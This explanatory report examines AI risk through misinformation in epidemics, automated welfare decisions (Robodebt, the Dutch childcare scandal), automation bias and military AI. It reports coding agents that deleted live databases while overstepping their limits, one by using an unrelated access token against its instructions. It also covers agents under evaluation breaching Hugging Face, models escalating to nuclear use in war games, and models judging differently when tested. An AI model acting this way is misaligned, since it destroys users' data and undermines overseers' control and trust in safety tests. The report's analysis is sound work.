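The expert panel that put the chance of a catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8% by 2030 could count severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe, as well as deaths. It is hard to see how false content alone could cause a million deaths. Most people who believe something false about an election carry on with their lives as normal. False content does much more harm when a population has to act together quickly, as in an epidemic or a war. In a war, false reports may also reach the commanders who decide whether to strike.

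The Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 took place amid armed conflict and a disputed election. Health workers had an effective vaccine almost from the start. In September, Patrick Vinck and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in the cities of Beni and Butembo and found that a quarter didn't believe the outbreak was real. Fewer than a third trusted local authorities to represent their interests. People who distrusted the authorities or believed false claims about the disease were less likely to say they would accept the vaccine or seek medical care.

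In December, the electoral commission excluded both cities from the presidential vote, citing Ebola as one reason. Both were opposition strongholds, and many residents already suspected that politicians had invented or exaggerated the disease. The next day, protesters attacked an Ebola centre in Beni, and patients fled. The outbreak lasted nearly two years and killed 2,287 people. Rumours contributed by making it harder to find patients and vaccinate the people around them, but armed groups also made parts of the region too dangerous for health workers.

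AI had nothing to do with this. Most of the false claims were easy to make up, and people believed them because decades of violence and neglect had given them good reason to distrust the government. This fits Simon and Altay's view that demand for false content matters more than its supply. Evidence from elections in calm, rich countries may therefore be a poor guide to what false content can do among people who are frightened and expect officials to lie.

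A small change in how many people accept a vaccine can determine whether an epidemic grows or dies out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each infected person would infect three others if nobody were vaccinated, and that the vaccine stops transmission completely. If 70% of people accept it, each case leads to an average of 0.9 more (3 × 0.3), and the outbreak dies out. If 60% accept it, each case leads to 1.2 more (3 × 0.4), and the outbreak grows. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases would have about 35 in the tenth round of infections at 70% acceptance, and about 620 at 60%.

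A chatbot that lowered vaccine acceptance by ten points among 2% of the population would hardly change those figures. Changing them substantially would require a ten-point fall across the whole population, which on present evidence neither AI advertising nor hidden persuasion could cause. Widespread distrust could cause such a fall, as could a wrong answer about the vaccine's safety from an assistant that most people consult, if it stayed uncorrected for the first few weeks. If the disease spread more easily than Ebola, reduced acceptance in those weeks could cause far more deaths than the whole Congolese outbreak.

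## Government and business: what happens when decisions are handed to automated systems

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can ignore it, but when a benefits office lets software make a decision, the person affected may hear nothing until a payment stops or a demand for money arrives. Organisations usually hand over decisions gradually. Most begin by asking a system for advice, and each later step seems small and reasonable to the people taking it.

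### From advice to action

A hypothetical office that decides claims for housing support has a four-month backlog. To reduce it, managers buy a system that reads each claim and recommends a decision. The backlog shrinks because caseworkers start from a draft instead of a blank form.

The managers still have a person approve every decision, partly because they want somebody to be accountable. A caseworker's approval also helps the office avoid legal challenges, because European data protection rules restrict decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing.

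Approval becomes routine because the system is usually right and the office has targets to meet. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer checks 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. The system gets 2% of cases wrong, or eight a day, and she catches half of them. She approves the other four, which adds up to 880 wrong decisions over 220 working days.

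The reviewer changes only 1% of the recommendations, so each correction costs the office two hours of her pay. With a second reviewer, each would have 144 seconds a case. If they then caught three-quarters of the errors, two a day would get through instead of four, but each extra correction would cost four hours' pay. Dropping the review and dealing with complaints can seem cheaper to an office short of money, but the office's accounts don't include the rent that a claimant can't pay after a wrong refusal. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. They judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing the risks.

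Without the review, eight wrong decisions go out each day instead of four. The office also loses its only regular count of the system's mistakes, and it can now decide more cases than a reviewer could check in a day. If it takes on 4,000 claims a day, it will get 80 wrong.

Staff's ability to work without the system fades last, because nobody pays them to practise work that the system does. A 2025 study provides some evidence of this from medicine. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopies. In examinations without the aid, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the housing office's system fails after five years, few of its staff may be able to decide a claim without it.

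### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead them to miss a problem that the machine failed to report, or to act on a false report.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students in a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, but when it occasionally failed to prompt them, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

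Training doesn't remove the problem. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and others published a year earlier, professional pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed that the engine was running normally. Nearly all of them shut the engine down.

Skill helps people somewhat in catching an automated system's errors. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. So an office whose staff lose their skill also loses some of its protection against the system's errors.

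Rare errors are hard to spot even when no machine has suggested an answer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. As a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors may therefore become harder to catch.

In later experiments by Mosier and Skitka, crews of two made about as many of these errors as people working alone. Telling participants that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions worked better than adding a second person. Most of these experiments planted errors far more often than a good system would make them, so their percentages don't apply to a real office or to human approval of military force, where the same bias matters.

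### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to compare the two and recover suspected overpayments. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the amount the person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked for evidence that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't provide it.

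Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits. She correctly reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. The averaging process assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so it looks as if she hid that amount each fortnight she was on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but the department has assumed that people on benefits earn the same amount all year, when many of them do casual or seasonal work.

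Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. By late 2016 the automated system was starting about 20,000 investigations a week. The department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, which argued for a royal commission. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, presumably using a wider definition.

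In 2014, before the system started, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Public criticism grew during 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system complied with the law, after an official had misled the investigators. In September 2019 the government's own Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process were unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government continued until that November, about five years after the first advice.

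The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the four other people it investigated.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the scheme continued. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against debts that rested on averaging. The department neither accepted his reasoning nor challenged it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". A challenge would have taken the question to the tribunal's second tier, which published its rulings, so other people in debt could have used them. Another 114 tribunal decisions accepted averaging without considering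 the relevant law.

Many people never got as far as an appeal. The department asked for evidence of earnings from as long ago as 2010 and treated failure to provide it as grounds for a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

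### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Before the system began in 2005, legislators considered but left out a clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the argument was that an authority with so many payments to make should "operate like a machine".

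In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang defrauded two other Dutch benefits, ministers demanded tougher checks. The authority used a risk model, software that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, to select suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. In other cases, when investigators suspected a childcare agency, officials stopped payments to all the parents who used it. They assumed that 80% of these parents were in the wrong, but nobody had data to support that figure.

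The authority could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €15,000 and failed to pay €200 of her contribution would owe the full €15,000. If officials also judged that she had acted with malice or gross negligence, they would refuse her a repayment plan based on what she could afford, and she would have to pay 24 equal instalments of €625. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for such plans on those grounds. Because parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, they often owed the most.

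Here too, the warnings started early. In 2009 the government's lawyer said that officials could reduce the allowance in proportion to the mistake and should judge each case on its merits. He called the harsher approach "arguable", and the tax authority chose it. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the National Ombudsman criticised the government's harsh fraud policy in several reports from 2010. In 2017 the Ombudsman described what had happened to the families at one childcare agency, but ministers treated it as an isolated case. The harsh approach lasted until October 2019.

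Parents who objected waited a long time for an answer, and the authority did not keep its review of their objections independent of the official who had made the original decision. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, approved the approach for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences". Officials then told ministers that these rulings left no legal alternative.

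The tax authority also had a financial reason to find fraud. It received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered this amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government had awarded them an average of about €40,400 each and had budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though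 debt may not have been the reason in every case.

The number of victims is now in dispute. People closely involved told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Many had said that the authority stopped their allowance without first sending a letter, but the authority had records of such letters, which the compensation scheme didn't use. Three months before that report, the Dutch Ministry of Finance had argued in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that a recorded letter doesn't prove a parent was not a victim, because officials may have wronged the parent in another way. The ministry says it can't give a number without reassessing every file.

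### Scale, authority and newer models

Before Robodebt, staff investigated by hand, and the work of building a case limited how many people they could accuse. After Robodebt automated the process, an extra letter cost the department almost nothing, but the person who received it might need days to find old payslips.

The Dutch case is more useful as evidence of how authorities rely on earlier judgments. The risk model gave officials a reason to suspect a parent, judges could defer to the officials' decision, and the rulings gave ministers a reason to leave the policy alone. Each could assume that someone else had checked properly, so a parent had to persuade one of them to re-examine the facts from the start.

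Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved advanced AI. Robodebt divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions that ruined people, and a witness quoted by NL Times testified that "They were not automated decisions". How much of the harm began with the risk model is unclear, since the group investigations started with human suspicion and the 2020 inquiry did not examine risk profiles. People often blame the Dutch scandal on an algorithm, which understates the responsibility of legislators and judges.

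So the two cases are little evidence of how often a newer model would be wrong. A current language model can read payslips and would probably detect that somebody worked for only half the year. That would help if managers let the model's findings override the averaging rule, but the lawyers had also raised the problem in 2014, and officials carried on. Newer models can also write a persuasive explanation for each decision, which might make a reviewer's job easier or make a wrong decision harder to question. Neither older system provides evidence about which effect to expect.

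Both scandals cost far less than the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Even the Dutch compensation budget is about an eighth of that. But both governments had courts, a free press and an ombudsman, and one still took five years to stop and the other ten.

### Company agents with too much permission

An agent in a company can do damage much faster than a benefits office. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). A freeze was supposed to rule out any changes to the system, but in practice it was only an instruction, and the agent could still alter the live data.

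On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted some clients' business, though PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

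Chandler (2026) writes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The agent was working in a test environment when its login details failed. Gizmochina reports that it then found an access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it. The token could delete live data, the cloud provider acted on the request at once, and the same request destroyed the backups. If any one of these had been different, the damage would probably have been much smaller. The backups failed, like the spare generators at Fukushima, because one event could reach both the main system and its backup.

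Headlines emphasized the agent's "confession". A model will usually give a plausible explanation when asked, but that explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. It is much easier to establish which actions the token allowed.

Amazon had made a similar point about an outage of its own. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at its cloud business had let an AI coding tool change a live system the previous December, and that the tool had deleted and rebuilt the system's environment. One service was down for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights rather than the AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because a company that gives an agent an employee's access rights loses the safeguard of an employee who would hesitate before deleting a live system.

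These incidents became public because a customer or an insider talked about them. Nobody has published a count of similar agents that ran without trouble, so we can't estimate from these three cases how often agents cause incidents like these.

A company can also carry on despite a warning, even when someone has the power to stop. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's on-call staff judged an alert insufficient reason to stop an evaluation, and that weeks later, in July 2026, the agents being tested reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

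### People make mistakes too

Human officials make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare automated systems with a perfect official. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *No response to hike in errors at Employee Insurance Agency* (2025) estimates that 32,770 people were probably receiving an incorrect incapacity benefit. Agency staff do much of the work on these benefits by hand, following complicated rules and using many outdated computer systems. The responsible minister had agreed with the agency that nearly 100% of payments would be correct, which gave everyone a false sense of security.

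Simple formulas are often more accurate than experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with a statistical rule, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, while the two were about equally accurate in the rest. An office that refuses to automate may therefore treat more people wrongly than one that automates, and it will probably keep them waiting longer.

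However, it also matters whether appeals correct the mistakes and who the mistakes affect. Suppose, with more invented figures, that caseworkers get 5% of 10,000 claims wrong and a system gets 2% wrong. The caseworkers make 500 mistakes and the system makes 200. Everyone who got a wrong decision then appeals. If a different caseworker looks at each appeal afresh and again gets 5% wrong, only 25 mistakes remain. If the office runs the appeals through the same system, it will get the same answers, and all 200 mistakes remain. The system's mistakes may also keep falling on the same sort of person, such as anyone with two part-time jobs, who will get the same wrong answer again next year.

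The caseworkers have this advantage only if they judge independently. Dutch officials applied one harsh rule, and the authority did not keep appeals separate from the original decision, so their errors were also repeated and correlated. An office could also send appeals against the system to a person, if it still employs someone who knows how to decide a claim and isn't inclined to trust the system. Where many organisations use the same system, moving to another organisation may not help either.

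One advantage of repeated errors is that a government can undo them together. A single formula had produced the Robodebt debts, so the Australian government could cancel them all as a group, and it did so after it had stopped raising debts on averaging alone. The Dutch government has had to examine parents' cases one at a time, and its recovery agency still employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff at the end of 2025. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a foundation handling claims for further damages was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027.

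Automation therefore seems suitable for decisions that are easy to reverse, where a lower error rate saves people trouble and errors are corrected before they do much harm. It is much less suitable for decisions that can make people lose their homes, unless somebody outside the system can both find a repeated error and force the office to act on it. Carney found the error in Robodebt in 2017, but the department kept sending letters for more than two years afterwards.

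## War: AI advice and automated action in military decisions

An air strike can't be reversed on appeal, as a wrong benefits decision can be, even if it takes years. Armed forces also have a reason to automate that benefits offices lack, because a commander who waits for a careful answer may lose to an enemy who doesn't wait.

### Four uses of the same model

Suppose a model that reads satellite photographs occasionally mistakes other vehicles for missile launchers, and it misidentifies a milk lorry. If the army uses the model to sort intelligence, an analyst opens the picture, sees a milk lorry and loses two minutes. If the model proposes targets, the lorry goes on a list for an officer to approve, and if the officer approves the strike in a hurry, the driver dies. If the model advises a commander in a crisis, the commander may read in a briefing that the enemy is moving its missiles. If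 the model guides a weapon that selects its own targets, the weapon hits the lorry before anyone has looked at the picture.

| Use | Who decides | Time to decide | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | An analyst | Usually hours or days | Wasted work, or a missed threat |
| Proposing targets | The officer who approves the strike | Seconds to days | The deaths of the wrong people |
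| Advising in a crisis | A commander or head of government | Minutes to weeks | An unnecessary war, at worst a nuclear one |
| Selecting targets | Whoever launches the weapon, in advance | Often none after launch | Deaths, and perhaps a clash that nobody ordered |

In practice the uses overlap. For example, an officer with too many images to review in the time available may treat a sorted list as a list of targets.

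### AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

The most detailed allegations concern Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army relied on it even though a sample check had found that about 10% of the marks were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

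The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify terrorists, and said analysts had to verify every target independently.

Outsiders can't check either version against the records. Both describe software that helped people choose targets, but they differ on how much checking those people did. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. Nobody can independently verify a target in 20 seconds, so either the officers' experience was unusual or the army often broke its own rules.

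The number of targets matters even if each target is correct. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that an AI-assisted system had produced 100 a day. Before then, a shortage of targets had limited the bombing, much as the work of building a case limited Australia's welfare investigators before Robodebt.

Less is public about American use. Fox News reported in 2026 that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and had said that humans made the final decisions. According to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Defense Department began in 2024 to use Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations. Neither source gives an error rate or the time people spent on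 each decision.

In Ukraine, both sides have fitted some drones with software that keeps following a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. These drones nearly fit the fourth use, but the pilot has usually chosen the target before the software takes over.

### What models do in simulated crises

Researchers can't test how a model would advise a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they use war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, ten times from each of three opening situations. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and models used nuclear weapons in a few runs. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

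In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games totaling 329 turns.

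At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were:

| Share of the model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

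Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, because a rule gave nuclear-level moves a 5% to 15% chance of going further than the player intended. If the chance is 10% per move, a player who makes ten of these moves has a 65% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9^10).

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

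Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look like the most restrained of the three models.

The game's rules may explain the result. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Some scenarios also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that uses a nuclear weapon to win a game may not recommend using one when advising a government.

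Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style in each, and that the same setting led one model to restraint and another to aggression. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Cold War history dictated how each model behaved, but a weaker one to the suspicion that the rules pushed all of them to escalate from different starting points. No people played the same game for comparison, so the 95% figure is hard to interpret. In an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which used a US–China crisis without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their responses shifted with the scenario.

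Later work gives more reason to doubt that any single game reveals a stable tendency. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fixed history and one decision, varying only the language, and its full title suggests asking in Japanese. Its results can't be taken as the advice models would give a real leader, because launching was always the best move under the game's rules and several models refuse to discuss a launch when asked directly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier findings that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changes what models decide. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states its finding in its title. If that finding holds generally, a model's behaviour in a safety test is a poor guide to its advice in use.

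The games show that a model's recommendation can depend on a deadline, a phrase or a language that the person asking may never have thought about, which is a serious fault in an adviser. They can't be used to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike. "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions," Payne writes. But Rivera and colleagues warned that officials swamped with information might carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the model in charge. Automation bias makes that more likely.

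### Nuclear danger without control of a weapon

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't control any missiles. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. The president may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond after officers detect a launch, check it and reach him. An AI system that summarises the evidence faster would give him more time. But if each side fears that the other's AI lets it plan and strike faster, both may prepare to respond sooner, leaving no extra time to decide.

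On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm without being sure. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

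Petrov may not have prevented a war on his own, since he didn't control any weapons and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with Washington were terrible, and a confirmed warning would have reached leaders who had minutes to act. His judgement kept a faulty reading from reaching them as a confirmed warning, and no missiles arrived.

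A second source of warning is valuable because it can rule out most false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a real surprise attack happens once in 1,000 years and that satellites raise a false alarm once in ten years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1%. If an independent radar that rejects 99% of false alarms also reports missiles, the chance rises to 50%, which is still far too low to justify a launch. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data and makes the same mistake with each, their agreement is much weaker evidence. A good model could also have recognised sunlight on clouds, so AI might reduce false alarms overall while making the remaining ones more convincing. In a crisis, fabricated video of an attack could add another false confirmation.

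Nuclear powers also rely on hiding some of their weapons, so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. AI might help an enemy find them by searching many satellite images or recordings of the sea. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an enemy can find and destroy each one with 90% probability, independently of the others. On average, about ten survive, and the chance that none survive is roughly 1 in 38,000. If the probability is 99% instead, an average of one survives, and the chance that none survive rises to 37%.

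Few governments would start a nuclear war with a 37% chance of escaping retaliation. But the country that owns the launchers doesn't know the enemy's real odds, so it may move them, put them on higher alert or plan to fire early. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND study that AI can be destabilising because an adversary believes it works, whether or not it does. Submarines in the open ocean remain very hard to find, which should reassure the countries that have them.

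Governments are also tempted to automate retaliation on purpose. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because people have less control over them. Such a threat might deter an attack, but it would also remove the person who might recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

### Can a developer set conditions on a state?

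The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited both but allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the limits as purely contractual. Like the instruction to Replit's agent not to touch a live database, they depended on compliance, because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

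In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", and in January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

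On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, or the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

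Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the risk designation was arbitrary. She noted that just after declaring Anthropic a threat, the department had told the company they were "very close" to a new contract. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C.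 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government's argument about control is reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a government that misuses force, but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

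On the other hand, the developer knows best where its model fails, and it can warn about those failures without trying to make military decisions, just as an aircraft manufacturer can warn against flying in ice. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, other developers may not disclose their doubts about how reliable their models are.

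A developer can currently refuse to sell on a state's terms, though the courts haven't settled how far the state may punish it for refusing. But the developer can't force the state to accept its conditions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised these concerns, and Lin agreed that the department was free to choose among them. A company with a much better model has some leverage, and in August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. But a limit set by one supplier lasts only until a rival offers something nearly as good, whereas a legal limit would bind all suppliers.

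### The rules on human control

The phrase "any lawful use" permits a great deal, because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level of judgment can differ between a missile-defence battery and a drone over a city.

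Nuclear policy is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in November 2024 President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision. Russia was not part of the 2022 commitments or the 2024 agreement. None of these promises is a treaty with inspectors. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so a president could still make it after reading an inaccurate summary written by an AI model. The American, British and French commitments also cover actions critical to informing the decision.

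International law on autonomous weapons is moving slowly. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, and the opponents included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

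The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, though Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or merely being open to negotiating one. A treaty among them would have some value but would not bind the countries best able to build the weapons.

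### A human with seconds to decide

Having a person approve an attack satisfies most of these rules on paper. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed an American pilot. A Pentagon review found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust it. In the Tornado case, the human in the loop had no good way to discover the mistake in time.

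People can also introduce the error. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but some of the crew, under pressure, reported that it was descending towards them. A machine that could overrule the crew might have prevented the attack.

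Petrov did better mainly because he had another source of evidence and time to consult it, rather than because he thought quickly. Doing nothing was also the safer mistake, because the Soviet Union could still have retaliated after a real attack. A Patriot crew that does nothing about a real missile may be dead within a minute. There is therefore a good case for automating missile defences, and people can control them more usefully beforehand, by deciding when to switch them on and which parts of the sky to exclude.

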